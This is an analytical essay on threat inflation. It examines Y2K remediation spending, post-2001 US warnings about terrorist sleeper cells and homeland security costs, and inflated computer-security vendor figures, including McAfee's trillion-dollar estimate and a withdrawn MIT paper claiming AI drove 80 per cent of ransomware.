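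The defenders' second argument is that Italy benefited from work done elsewhere. When a software company corrects its product, every customer can use the correction, and multinational companies had repaired the systems in their Italian offices along with the rest. Thomas believes the early starters rescued the late ones in this way. Quiggin answers that advisers had insisted on checking vast numbers of individual devices, which no foreign company could have done for Italy. He also asks why Australia, whose government put national spending at A$12 billion, did not copy the Italians.

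His question is a fair one for Australia, but countries could not all have waited for one another to make the repairs. Because the main software had already been corrected elsewhere, Italy's experience shows only how much difference a country made by spending heavily at home, and that difference seems to have been small. It does not show what would have happened if nobody had fixed anything.

The Senate committee also believed it had underestimated how much work lagging countries did in the last two months of 1999. Many rolled back their computers' clocks, kept extra staff on duty or switched to manual operation over the new year. Their success suggests that short, cheap programmes could deal with much of the problem, though these again relied on tools and experience from countries that had started earlier.

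Almost nobody checked these questions independently. The Australian government's report on its programme ran to 17 pages and did not compare costs with benefits. The Senate committee judged that the American effort had been justified, but it had spent two years urging people to make it. The International Y2K Cooperation Center credited its own network with averting a crisis, according to International Information Programs (2000). Thomas and Quiggin also had a stake in the answer, since Thomas had sold repairs and Quiggin had publicly predicted that the spending would prove wasteful.

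### The fault, the collapse and the spending

Before 2000, engineers repeatedly showed that the date fault made programs produce wrong ages and false expiry dates and occasionally shut down. Repairing bank, payroll, hospital and air traffic systems in advance was sensible, as the Down's syndrome tests show. Those systems had few failures in January 2000 partly because of the repairs, an example of the prevention paradox, in which successful prevention makes a danger look overstated.

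The predictions of collapse were threat inflation. They relied on large numbers of embedded systems failing at once. In early 1999 experts still expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips to fail, but by the last quarter of the year analysis of test results had cut that estimate to 0.001 per cent. For 7 billion devices, that is a drop from at least 140 million failures to 70,000. Thomas accepts that computer systems also depended on each other less than people had feared, so one failure seldom led to others. Forecasters could reasonably have worried about embedded systems in 1997, when few people had tested them, but they had much less excuse by late 1999.

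Quiggin is right that the blanket spending was largely unnecessary, particularly on checking everything in offices and small firms, where a failure would have been obvious and easy to repair. His case that most of the money was wasted is weaker, because some of it bought new equipment that organisations would soon have needed anyway, and the totals do not list that equipment separately. One region of the British customs service used its new inventory to cut its local administrative systems by almost 60 per cent. The consultants helped to cause the overspending and profited from it, but many of their customers would have overspent without them, because a manager could lose his job over a failure but probably not over an unnecessary repair.

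## Terrorism and the homeland security industry, 2001–2015

Companies could test the year 2000 warnings on their own computers, but nobody could run a similar test for terrorists hiding in American cities. The warnings about terrorists also followed a catastrophe. On 11 September 2001, 19 members of al-Qaeda, the Islamist network led by Osama bin Laden, hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Some of them had lived in the United States for more than a year, so officials had good reason to ask how many others were in the country. For years they said there were hundreds or thousands, but the FBI found almost none.

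### How many terrorists were in the country

In 2002 some intelligence officials estimated that as many as 5,000 people in the United States had a connection to al-Qaeda. According to CBS News' *FBI Tracking Terrorists On U.S. Soil*, the number covered everyone in the "realm of suspicion", including people who might know of terrorist activity but take no part in it. Officials put the hardcore members who might harm Americans in the low hundreds or fewer. Even prominent critics of American counter-terrorism spending could miss this distinction. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), by the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart, describes the estimate as one of 5,000 al-Qaeda "operatives".

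Part of the suspicion came from al-Qaeda's training camps in Afghanistan. Officials believed that 15,000 to 20,000 men had passed through them since 1996, according to the Associated Press' *Al-Qaida tentacles circle the world, Bush contends* (2002). In September 2002 a senior Justice Department official told UPI (2002) that the size of the camps was a reason to expect "sleeper cells", groups of agents who live quietly in a country until they receive orders. But the number of men trained in the camps did not show how many had entered the United States. A month later FBI officials told UPI (2002) that al-Qaeda had cells in most American cities with sizable Islamic communities.

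The FBI's director, Robert Mueller (not the political scientist), gave the Senate a more careful account in February 2003. In *Testimony of Robert S. Mueller, III, Director, FBI* (2003), he said the bureau strongly suspected several hundred extremists in the country of links to al-Qaeda. These extremists, he said, focused mainly on fundraising, recruitment and training, though al-Qaeda could mobilise some of them for an attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Al Qaeda Lurking in U.S., FBI Warns* went well beyond his text, opening with the claim that hundreds of operatives were in hiding and "planning potentially catastrophic attacks".

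The CIA's director, George Tenet, testified beside him that the reports that had just led the government to raise its public alert level were "the most specific we have seen". According to PBS NewsHour's *Al-Qaida Remains "Resourceful, Merciless" Threat to U.S* (2003), they pointed to a possible strike within a week with a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material. No strike came. StrategyPage (2003), a military news website, cited two law enforcement officials who believed that a captured al-Qaeda member had invented a key part of the information. That is thin evidence, and even if the tip was false, officials could have honestly believed it.

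Later warnings were often more definite. Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, announced in 2003 that extremists abroad expected that attacks rivalling or exceeding those of 2001 would happen soon. In 2004 Attorney General John Ashcroft said that al-Qaeda's arrangements for an attack in the next few months were 90 per cent complete. In 2007 Tenet, by then out of office, said on television that his "operational intuition" was that al-Qaeda had sent a second or third wave of agents into the United States around 2001, though he admitted he could not prove it. Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, said a few months later that he had a gut feeling there would be an attack that summer.

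### What the searches found

By the time Tenet and Chertoff spoke, the FBI had been looking for sleeper agents for more than five years. In February 2005 its analysts had written in a secret 32-page assessment, "To date, we have not identified any true 'sleeper' agents in the US". They did not doubt that al-Qaeda wanted to attack, but were unsure whether it could. On the day the assessment was issued, Robert Mueller told the Senate, "I am concerned about what we are not seeing." ABC News made the finding public three weeks later in *Secret FBI Report Questions Al Qaeda Capabilities* (2005). In July 2007 the US intelligence agencies agreed that they had found "only a handful" of people in the country with ties to al-Qaeda's senior leaders since 2001, according to The Washington Times (2007). They still expected al-Qaeda to try harder to place agents there.

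That forecast had some support. In 2009 a man with a bomb in his underwear tried to destroy an airliner over Detroit, and in 2010 another man left a car bomb in New York's Times Square. Both had trained abroad, and both bombs failed. The deadliest Islamist attack in the United States after September 11, 2001, and before the end of 2015 killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Using counts from three research groups, Mueller and Stewart estimated that Islamist extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones in the years after 2001.

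In the autumn of 2001 it was reasonable to expect more large attacks. Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, later recalled that any security expert would have predicted "dozens and dozens". The officials who spoke of hidden cells in 2002 had little evidence, but they had also had little time to search. By 2007 most of the evidence was against such a threat, so Chertoff's gut feeling and Tenet's intuition are much clearer cases of threat inflation.

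### The spending and the contractors

Mueller and Stewart estimate that between 2001 and 2011 the United States spent $690 billion more on domestic security than it would have at the 2001 level. Federal homeland security accounted for $360 billion of this, and intelligence, state and local governments, and private companies accounted for $110 billion each. Their better-known total of over a trillion dollars includes another $417 billion for indirect costs, such as the time passengers lost at airports.

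The Washington Post's *A hidden world, growing beyond control* (2010) reported a two-year investigation of the secret part of this system. It counted 1,271 government organisations and 1,931 companies working on counter-terrorism, homeland security and intelligence, and estimated that 854,000 people held top-secret clearances. The Week's *'Top Secret America'* adds that the government had created or reorganised at least 263 of the organisations in response to the attacks, so most of them were not new. Fandom's *Top Secret America*, a wiki summary of the series, puts the number of contractors among the people with clearances at about 265,000. Recruiting firms could charge nearly $50,000 for finding someone with a clearance. Priest and Arkin (2010) report in *Top Secret America* that 8 of the 22 stars on the CIA's memorial wall for deaths since 2001 stand for contractors.

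Nobody could tell the reporters whether the system worked. John Vines, a retired general who had reviewed the Defense Department's most sensitive programmes, said that "we consequently can't effectively assess whether it is making us more safe". In an interview before he resigned as director of national intelligence, Dennis Blair defended the apparent duplication as work tailored to different customers. But weeks later he described the national attitude after 2001 as "if it's worth doing, it's probably worth overdoing".

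In October 2012, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported on fusion centres, which are state and local offices, partly financed by the Department of Homeland Security, where police and federal officials share intelligence. The investigators reviewed 13 months of the centres' reports and found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to break up an active plot. The department could only estimate that it had spent between $289 million and $1.4 billion on the centres since 2003. It rejected the findings as out of date.

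The department also spent money without first estimating what it would achieve. In 2010 it began installing full-body scanners at airports, at an eventual cost of $1.2 billion a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, had called a cost-benefit study important, but Mueller and Stewart found no sign that anyone had done one. When officials decided which places to protect, they often added a score of up to 80 for a site's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack to a score of up to 20 for the likelihood of one. A site that nobody would ever attack could therefore score 80, while one that terrorists were certain to attack, but with moderate damage, might score 70. Under the usual method, which multiplies likelihood by loss, the first site would score zero.

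Contractors and government agencies both gained from this spending. Robert Mueller told the Senate in 2003 that the FBI had raised its counter-terrorism staff by 36 per cent since the attacks. However, the warnings that made headlines came from officials, so contractors did not need to invent a threat the government was already describing. The industry's size helps explain why the spending continued, but it is weak evidence about where the fear came from.

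### How many attacks the spending would have to stop

Mueller and Stewart judge the spending by break-even analysis, which avoids having to guess how many attacks would have happened without it. They calculate how many attacks the spending would need to deal with each year to be worth its cost:

*attacks per year = extra yearly spending ÷ (loss from one attack × share of risk removed)*

For the spending they use $75 billion, the amount by which federal, state and local governments had raised their yearly outlays by 2009, after inflation. They leave out private spending and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They assume that the security measures already in place in 2001, together with a more watchful public, removed half the risk, and that the new money removed another 45 per cent. For the loss they begin with $100 million, a high figure for a small bombing like the one attempted in Times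 Square:

*$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667*

The new measures would thus have to protect against more than four such attacks a day. The 45 per cent is a guess, though a generous one, and changing it makes little difference. If the new money had removed all the risk, the answer would still be 750 attacks a year. The loss from one attack matters far more, as Mueller and Stewart's own figures show:

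| Loss from one attack | Comparable event | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | small bombing | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings, 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | 11 September 2001 | about 1 a year |
| $1 trillion | nuclear bomb in a port | 1 in 6 years |
| $5 trillion | nuclear bomb in central New York | 1 in 30 years |

The result applies to the spending as a whole, and some parts may have been good value. Stewart and Mueller apply the same method to individual measures in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*. They consider cutting the air marshal service's budget by three quarters, to $300 million a year, and fitting every American airliner with a second barrier to protect the cockpit, for $13.5 million a year.

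Their argument from insurance is less convincing. In 2009 the typical premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541. They infer that insurers put the yearly chance of an attack on such a property below one in 30,000. But insurers had stopped offering this cover after 2001 and resumed only when the government agreed to share the losses, so the premium understates the risk.

### Why the claims met so little resistance

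In a democracy, open debate is supposed to expose false alarms, an idea that political scientists call the marketplace of ideas. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, studied why that did not happen before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Bush administration presented partly as a defence against terrorism. The administration claimed that Saddam Hussein was working with al-Qaeda, was close to having nuclear weapons and could not be deterred. Kaufmann found that almost none of this held up, and that the information to refute it was available before the war.

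He offers four signs that separate inflation from ordinary caution: claims beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, worst-case assertions on a series of unrelated questions, stricter standards for reassuring evidence than for alarming evidence, and circular reasoning. The search for sleeper cells involved some circular reasoning. Robert Mueller called the cells that the FBI had not found the greatest threat, and two years later he treated the lack of evidence as a cause for concern. In 1959, the experts advising the CIA on Soviet missiles had reasoned the same way about factories and launch sites that nobody could see.

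Kaufmann gives five reasons why debate failed before the Iraq war. Leaders could redefine the question, from containing Iraq to preventing a terrorist attack. They controlled the intelligence and could release only the parts that suited them. People trusted the President more than outside critics. The press, independent experts and the opposition party were too weak to correct him, and the shock of the September 11 attacks made everyone less sceptical. Ronald Krebs offered a competing explanation in *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005). A contributor to the volume edited by Cramer and Thrall argues that the decisive fight was in Congress, over the resolution that authorised the war.

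Most of Kaufmann's causes also applied to the warnings about terrorists at home. The FBI held the evidence, and Robert Mueller did not explain how the bureau had reached the figures he gave senators in 2003. The senators did not press him and asked mostly about Iraq. But Kaufmann argues that in the Iraq case officials had already made up their minds and chose intelligence to fit. The secret FBI assessment of 2005 does not show that kind of deceit. It described how little the bureau had found, and Mueller told senators at a public hearing that this worried him.

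Politicians also had little to gain by correcting an alarm. The journalist James Fallows, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, observed that a politician who backs more security can never be proved wrong, since he can say that the measures worked if no attack comes and that the country needs more of them if one does. A politician who wants to spend less takes the blame for any attack. Managers who approved every year 2000 repair were in a similar position. Still, the pressure may be weaker than politicians think. Michael Bloomberg, Giuliani's successor as mayor, told people worried about terrorism in 2007 to "get a life", and voters re-elected him two years later. Mueller and Stewart also report that Britain, which faced a greater threat from its own residents, spent proportionally less than half as much as the United States without its leaders suffering for it.

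### Foiled plots and invisible deterrence

Defenders of the spending reply that attacks were rare because the authorities stopped them. By February 2003 the FBI had charged 197 suspected terrorists and convicted 99, but it is hard to tell how many attacks these cases prevented. Authorities told the Los Angeles Times that none of the prosecutions was for plotting an attack on American soil, although Robert Mueller's list included three Americans arrested over a plan to blow up an Islamic centre in Florida. Many of the other cases involved money, false documents or training abroad.

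Passengers and crew overpowered the men who tried to blow up airliners with a shoe bomb in 2001 and an underwear bomb in 2009, and a street pedlar reported the smoking car in Times Square. Michael Sheehan, a former New York police official responsible for counter-terrorism, believed that the most important work since 2001 had relied on existing capacity. These examples and Sheehan's view support police work and public vigilance, and weaken the case for the new programmes. Mueller and Stewart also point out that even if every known plot had succeeded, the damage would have been far less than the spending needed to prevent to justify itself.

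Deterrence is harder to assess because of the prevention paradox: nobody can count the terrorists who gave up before they began. The best evidence comes from countries that did less. Britain spent proportionally much less than the United States, and its worst attack of the decade, in London in 2005, killed 52 people. But Britain had also greatly increased its spending. The United States had also driven al-Qaeda from its base in Afghanistan and captured or killed many of its leaders, which may have protected every Western country, whatever each spent at home. The chief planner of the 2001 attacks told interrogators that his hardest task had been getting his men into the United States, so border controls probably deterred some people, though he was describing the controls in place before the new spending.

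### Why an average year can mislead

Counting deaths in ordinary years has a more serious weakness, because a few very large attacks can account for much of the harm. Terrorist attacks follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most events are small but enormous ones are much less rare than the typical event would suggest. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) uses a database that records 2,749 deaths in the attack on New York and about 500 in the next largest attack.

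They set out to learn whether an attack of that size was a freak. They took records of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007, removed the attack on New York, and fitted curves to those that killed at least ten people. To allow for chance in the record, they drew 10,000 random samples from it, fitted the curve to each, and averaged the results. With one of these curves, called a power law, attacks ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare. The chance that any given attack would kill at least 2,749 people came out at 0.000027, which is tiny, but there were many attacks:

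*1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274 ≈ 0.30*

The chance of at least one such attack somewhere in the world over those 40 years was therefore about 30 per cent. Two other curves fitted the record about equally well and gave lower probabilities. A power law that let the cut-off of ten deaths vary gave 35 per cent, so the paper's range is 11 to 35 per cent. The paper also makes three forecasts for the decade from 2012, each assuming a different number of deadly attacks per year.

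| Curve | 1968–2007 | 2012–2021, 400 attacks a year | 2012–2021, 2,000 a year | 2012–2021, 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

The middle forecast assumes that attacks continue at about their 2007 level, when the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan accounted for much of the total. All the forecasts cover more than the United States.

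Other statisticians disputed the method. Paddock's *Editorial* (2013), which introduced the paper in the journal, records doubts about how best to model extreme events and whether attacks are independent of one another. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects to predicting rare events from history alone. Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that the record already reflects past prevention efforts, so they cannot estimate how many attacks there would have been without them.

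Their forecasts can still be compared with the break-even figures. At $200 billion an attack, the new spending breaks even at about 0.83 attacks like that of 2001 a year, which Mueller and Stewart round to one. With 2,000 terrorist attacks of all sizes a year, the highest forecast is a 46 per cent chance of an attack at least that large over a decade, or about 6 per cent a year. That is about a fourteenth of the break-even rate. But some attacks would be worse than that of 2001. Under the power law, attacks at least that large would kill on average 3.5 times as many people as the one in New York. If losses grow in proportion, the average loss is $700 billion, and the spending breaks even with one such attack every four years. The forecast implies one every 16 years, for the whole world. Allowing for the heavy tail therefore narrows the gap from a factor of about 14 to about four.

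The tail is even heavier for international attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries. Attacks ten times as deadly are only about 8.5 times as rare, so each larger class of attack adds more expected deaths than the one below it, and in theory the average is infinite. A cost-benefit calculation then depends on how large an attack the analyst thinks possible, which nobody can learn from the record. Someone who believes that terrorists would otherwise explode a nuclear bomb in New York every 30 years can justify the whole $75 billion. Mueller and Stewart reply that such a person should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism, since most of the budget went to protection against much smaller attacks.

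## Computer-security vendors and their figures, 1992–2025

After 2001, officials rather than contractors gave most of the public warnings about terrorists. In computer security, the vendors gave the warnings themselves and supplied many of the statistics that governments and newspapers repeated. Criminals did write viruses, steal data and extort money throughout this period, and the disputes were nearly always about figures.

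### The Michelangelo virus

Michelangelo was a small program that spread between IBM-compatible personal computers on infected disks. On 6 March, the artist's birthday, it destroyed data on the machines it had reached. Cluley's *Memories of the Michelangelo virus* credits Roger Riordan, an Australian antivirus specialist, with discovering it in February 1991.

Early in February 1992 John McAfee, who ran one of the leading American makers of antivirus software, began saying that the Michelangelo virus might hit 5 million computers. Reuters and the Associated Press sent the number around the world. Smith's *The Little Virus That Didn't* reviewed the coverage a few weeks after the virus's trigger date had passed. McAfee told Smith that the projection came from a study that had found the virus on 15 per cent of the computers at 600 sites. By some estimates the United States had more than 35 million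 computers, and 15 per cent of that is about 5 million, so McAfee may have done little more than multiply the two figures. The forecast would be sound only if the 600 sites were typical, and sites with a reason to look for a virus probably were not.

McAfee denied that he had forecast 5 million. He said he had always given reporters a range of 50,000 to 5 million and told them to take their pick. The top of that range was a hundred times the bottom, which made it almost useless to a computer owner, and most reporters used the worst case. Charles Rutstein of the International Computer Security Association, a for-profit consulting group, was telling them to expect no more than 10,000 infected computers worldwide. By 2 March McAfee's figure seems to have fallen to one million, according to Vice's *How the Michelangelo Virus Infected Us*. The day before the virus was due to strike, The Washington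 Post still ran the headline "Deadly Virus Set to Wreak Havoc Tomorrow".

On 6 March a CNN crew waited at McAfee's offices, but the expected disaster did not happen. USA Today and the Associated Press could find only a few thousand affected machines. Their count included 2,400 at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, where only 400 computers had any virus and few of those had Michelangelo. McAfee later put the worldwide total at 10,000. He had counted the victims who telephoned him and guessed that they were 5 per cent of the total, which implies about 500 calls. Trend Micro, which also sells antivirus software, likewise puts infections at only a few thousand in *The Michelangelo Virus, 25 Years Later*.

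Some reporters and vendors replied that the warnings had prevented wider damage. John Schneidawind of USA Today said that everyone's computer would have crashed if the press had paid little attention. The publicity surely led some people to check their machines. But if 5 million computers had carried the virus and 10,000 lost data, the owners of 499 in every 500 would have had to remove it or leave the machine switched off. No publicity campaign works that well, so most of those infections cannot have existed.

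Many articles left out, or mentioned only in passing, that McAfee's firm had sold more than 7 million copies of its Viruscan program and expected revenue of over $20 million that year. He also chaired the non-profit Computer Virus Industry Association, and USA Today identified him by that title. He told Smith that he had never contacted a reporter and that the scare had cost him money. His program was shareware, which people could copy and were trusted to pay for, and many of the callers had not paid. Smith gives no sales figures for the weeks before 6 March, so it is unclear whether the scare raised sales. McAfee was right that large, respected companies had shipped the virus with new computers and software, a fact the coverage mostly ignored.

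### A trillion dollars

In 2008 the company McAfee had founded commissioned a report on how the economic downturn was affecting data theft. A marketing firm surveyed about 1,000 technology executives around the world, and a computer-security centre at Purdue University analysed the answers and helped to write the report. The company published it in January 2009 in Davos, during the World Economic Forum. The average company in the survey had lost $4.6 million worth of intellectual property, such as designs and formulas, in a year. The report gave no worldwide total, but the press release announced that companies had lost more than $1 trillion.

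For ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, Maass and Rajagopalan (2012) found out where the total came from. A group of McAfee's technology, marketing and sales staff had taken the average loss per company and multiplied it by the number of similar companies in the countries surveyed. The company did not publish that number, but we can work backwards to it:

*$1 trillion ÷ $4.6 million ≈ 217,000 companies*

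Each executive who answered therefore represented more than 200 companies. The method assumes that the other 216,000 companies lost as much on average as the ones that replied, and that the executives knew what their losses were worth. A company whose blueprint is copied still has the original, and may never learn whether anyone made money from the copy.

The Purdue researchers had not produced the figure. Jackie Rees Ulmer saw it in a draft of the press release a few days before publication and told McAfee she was concerned. She could not recall the details of the conversation, but said she would almost certainly have called the number unsupportable. McAfee's spokesman said Purdue never told the company that. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor of security engineering listed as a contributor to the report, learned of the total only when McAfee announced it, and called its intellectual quality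 "below abysmal".

Four months later President Obama used the figure in his first major speech on cybersecurity. His administration's policy review also cited it, with a footnote to the press release. Melissa Hathaway, who had led the review, told ProPublica that she had been comfortable with the number because it seemed to come from the Purdue researchers. She stopped using it once she asked how McAfee had calculated it. McAfee published it again in 2011. In July 2012 General Keith Alexander, head of the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, cited it while urging Congress to pass a cybersecurity law. The bill's main sponsors, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins, had also used it. The figure was easy to check against the size of the world economy. As Wired's British edition pointed out, a trillion dollars was 1.6 per cent of annual world output.

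Alexander gave a second figure in the same speech, and nobody could trace its origin. He credited Symantec, McAfee's main rival, with an estimate that American companies lost $250 billion a year to the theft of intellectual property. Symantec had published the number in a 2011 report, with a footnote to a legal paper that does not contain it. The footnote should have cited another paper, which cited a 2003 speech by Robert Mueller, then the FBI director. The FBI said it had not developed the number and referred ProPublica to a Justice Department document, which credited the US Trade Representative. That office said the figure came from industry and pointed to a Chamber of Commerce paper, which attributed it to the FBI.

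The security firms' estimates also differed widely. Communications of the ACM's *Cybercrime* contrasts Symantec's estimate of $110 billion a year worldwide with McAfee's, which was about ten times as much. A later study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found numerous flaws in the method behind the trillion-dollar estimate, according to International Business Times' *Global Cost Of Hacking Exaggerated*. The vendors gained from large numbers, but Alexander and the senators, who had not calculated the figures they used, also wanted large numbers to help pass a bill.

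### How one answer becomes ten billion dollars

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, explain why surveys produce such unreliable totals. Both men worked at Microsoft, which had an interest of its own in making computer crime look small, but anyone can check their arithmetic. A survey of 1,000 people that represents a population of 200 million multiplies every answer by 200,000. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the total:

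*$50,000 × (200,000,000 ÷ 1,000) = $10 billion*

Errors in the answers do not cancel out, because a reported loss cannot be less than zero but has no upper limit. If someone who lost $200 reports no loss, the estimated total falls by $40 million, but if they report $50,000, perhaps from anger or a misplaced decimal point, it rises by nearly $10 billion.

A few extreme answers can distort official surveys too. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, surveyed nearly 5,000 people about identity theft and discarded two answers that would have added $37.3 billion to its estimate of $15.6 billion. With those answers included, the 2006 figure would have been about $53 billion, similar to the $47 billion and $54 billion that Florêncio and Herley give as the commission's estimates for 2004 and 2008. The totals alone do not show whether the other surveys kept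 similar answers.

Losses from computer crime are also heavy-tailed, as deaths from terrorism are, so a few victims account for most of the money. Among complaints of losses that the Internet Crime Complaint Center, a US government office, passed to the police, the average loss was $5,580 but the median, the loss of the victim in the middle, was $575. In a distribution that uneven, Florêncio and Herley calculate, 1 per cent of the victims suffer 78 per cent of the losses. Even with the milder concentration of American household wealth, the share of the total that belongs to the worst-hit victims follows this rule:

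*share of losses ≈ (share of victims)^0.242*

If 2 per cent of people have suffered some crime, a survey of 1,000 will find about 20 victims, each of whom is 5 per cent of the victims. Since 0.05 to the power of 0.242 is about 0.48, the surveyors should expect almost half of their national estimate to come from one person. If that person invented the loss, the estimate is nearly twice what it should be. When the Federal Reserve measures wealth, it avoids this problem by surveying several hundred very rich households separately. Surveys of hacking losses can't do the same, because nobody has a list of the worst-hit victims.

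A bad survey can also underestimate losses if it misses the few largest victims. Companies often hide break-ins for fear of losing customers, and some never notice them. Nick Akerman, a lawyer who contributed to McAfee's report, told ProPublica that the problem was enormous but he did not see how anyone could put a dollar figure on it. The statistical faults show that the trillion-dollar estimate had no sound basis, but the true loss could still have been large.

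The alternative, which Anderson and several colleagues used in 2012 and again in 2019, is to estimate each kind of crime separately from the best available records and add up the results. A mistake then distorts only its own category, and readers can see which categories have weak evidence, but the method misses crimes that nobody records. The two approaches can give very different answers even for one crime. In 2007 a survey by the research firm Gartner put the share of people who fell for phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords, ten times higher than three estimates that did not use surveys. One of the three was Florêncio and Herley's own, and another came from Trusteer, a security vendor that had measured real attacks.

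### Claims that no evidence can refute

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that much security advice, unlike a loss estimate, cannot be proved wrong. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation proves that a system is secure. One break-in therefore refutes a vendor's claim that its product is enough to keep a company safe, but nothing can refute the claim that no company is safe without the product. A company that has gone ten years without the product and without a known break-in may have been lucky, may have been hacked without noticing, or may be hacked tomorrow.

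Evidence can therefore add precautions to the list but never remove one, even if it is mistaken. Herley writes that the response to new information can only be "to ratchet upward", and adds that people then have no systematic way to rank their precautions. Politicians who backed more counter-terrorism spending after 2001 were equally hard to refute.

Herley's argument applies to claims about whether a system is secure at all, but claims about how often something happens can be tested. An insurer can compare break-ins among clients with and without a given precaution, much as economists compared Italy with the United States after the year 2000. Vendors seldom publish such comparisons, and a customer could reasonably ask for one before buying.

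### Eight gangs and 80 per cent

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper issued in April 2025 by a research group at the MIT Sloan School of Management, stated that AI drove 80 per cent of ransomware attacks. The exact figure was 80.83 per cent, or 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells AI software for measuring cyber risk.

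The paper's own tables show how it reached this percentage. It counts all 2,272 attacks by eight criminal groups in 2024 as AI-enabled. The 2,811 attacks that it calls the total on record are exactly the 2024 attacks by the ten groups in another of its tables. That total excludes attacks by any other gang. The paper describes all ten groups as users of AI, but leaves Play and Medusa out of the 2,272. The percentage is therefore the eight groups' share of attacks by those ten groups.

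| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Counted in the 80.83 per cent | Source cited in the list of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | yes | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | yes | US government advisory |
| Play | 340 | no | |
| Akira | 314 | yes | web page expecting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | no | |
| BlackBasta | 189 | yes | US government advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | yes | US government advisory |
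| Cactus | 93 | yes | blog post by a security vendor |
| DragonForce | 84 | yes | vendor's page on one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | yes | vendor's research on "AI-powered ransomware" |

The four groups with government advisories account for three quarters of the attacks counted as AI-enabled. None of those advisories mentions AI, according to *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025). Judging by the titles of the listed sources, only FunkSec's is about AI that a gang was already using. FunkSec carried out fewer than 3 per cent of the 2,811 attacks.

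Even if the labels were correct, they would not support the claim. A gang that uses a chatbot to translate its emails still breaks into networks by other means, so it is wrong to count all its attacks as AI-driven. The paper also gave WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread in 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

The paper drew little public criticism for six months. In September 2025 Sivesind (2025) wrote on a security news site, in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, that the figure was not theoretical and came from "comprehensive, real-world data". At the end of October, Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks many of the gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He said it wrongly claimed that one gang, REvil, had used AI to set its ransom demands, and that the sources it cited did not say so. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, said he had laughed at the title and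 laughed harder at the methods.

MIT Sloan took the paper down and replaced it with a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent ...", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Michael Siegel, its lead author, said the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing and that someone should find a way to measure it. That is a reasonable position, but the paper had said that its research confirmed the threat with "hard data". MIT also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

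Gooding, whose article appeared on another security vendor's website, notes that the paper ended by urging companies to adopt AI in managing cyber risk and cited Safe Security's marketing material. The MIT group is a consortium whose corporate members pay to collaborate on research. Outsiders do not know whether Safe Security influenced the percentage, and the MIT researchers may just have trusted a dataset they should have checked. MIT's name gave the number credibility, as Purdue's had for McAfee's trillion-dollar figure, but neither university provided an independent check of the figure that made the headlines.

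Beaumont had never seen an AI ransomware incident, but that does not settle how common they were, because nobody can prove that a gang has never used AI. The paper still needed to provide evidence for its claim, and other investigators who looked found little. Gooding compared the paper with the 2025 threat report of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which described criminals using AI for phishing emails, cloned voices and sorting stolen data. Researchers had demonstrated ransomware that used AI, but ENISA had not seen it in real attacks.

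### What the accurate warnings had in common

The ransomware gangs were real. Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, found in its 2025 study that ransomware played a part in 44 per cent of confirmed data breaches. The American government published advisories on LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta. By the withdrawn paper's count, LockBit carried out 1,151 attacks in 2023. Security firms such as Symantec and Sophos had studied how ransomware worked well before most of these groups existed. A sceptic who ignored them because McAfee had exaggerated in 1992 and 2009 would have made a serious mistake.

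Verizon counts break-ins and does not measure the money lost. Any estimate of ransomware losses has to allow for victims who never report an attack or a payment. Verizon's 44 per cent is a share of the breaches that investigators confirmed, which may not resemble the rest. Even so, the harm is much better documented than the trillion dollars was, because it consists of separate attacks that victims, police and rival firms can each confirm.

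The vendors' better warnings usually described something they had observed and others could look for. Mandiant and Sophos, which investigate break-ins, report that attackers mostly get in with stolen passwords and through accounts that lack a second login check. Verizon's data support this finding, and Beaumont, who has no product in the dispute, agrees. A company can respond by switching on the second check, often without buying anything. Thomas Rid, a cybersecurity expert at King's College London, made a similar distinction in 2012 when he praised Symantec's "outstanding work on threat analysis" but added that the firm still gained from making the world look more dangerous.

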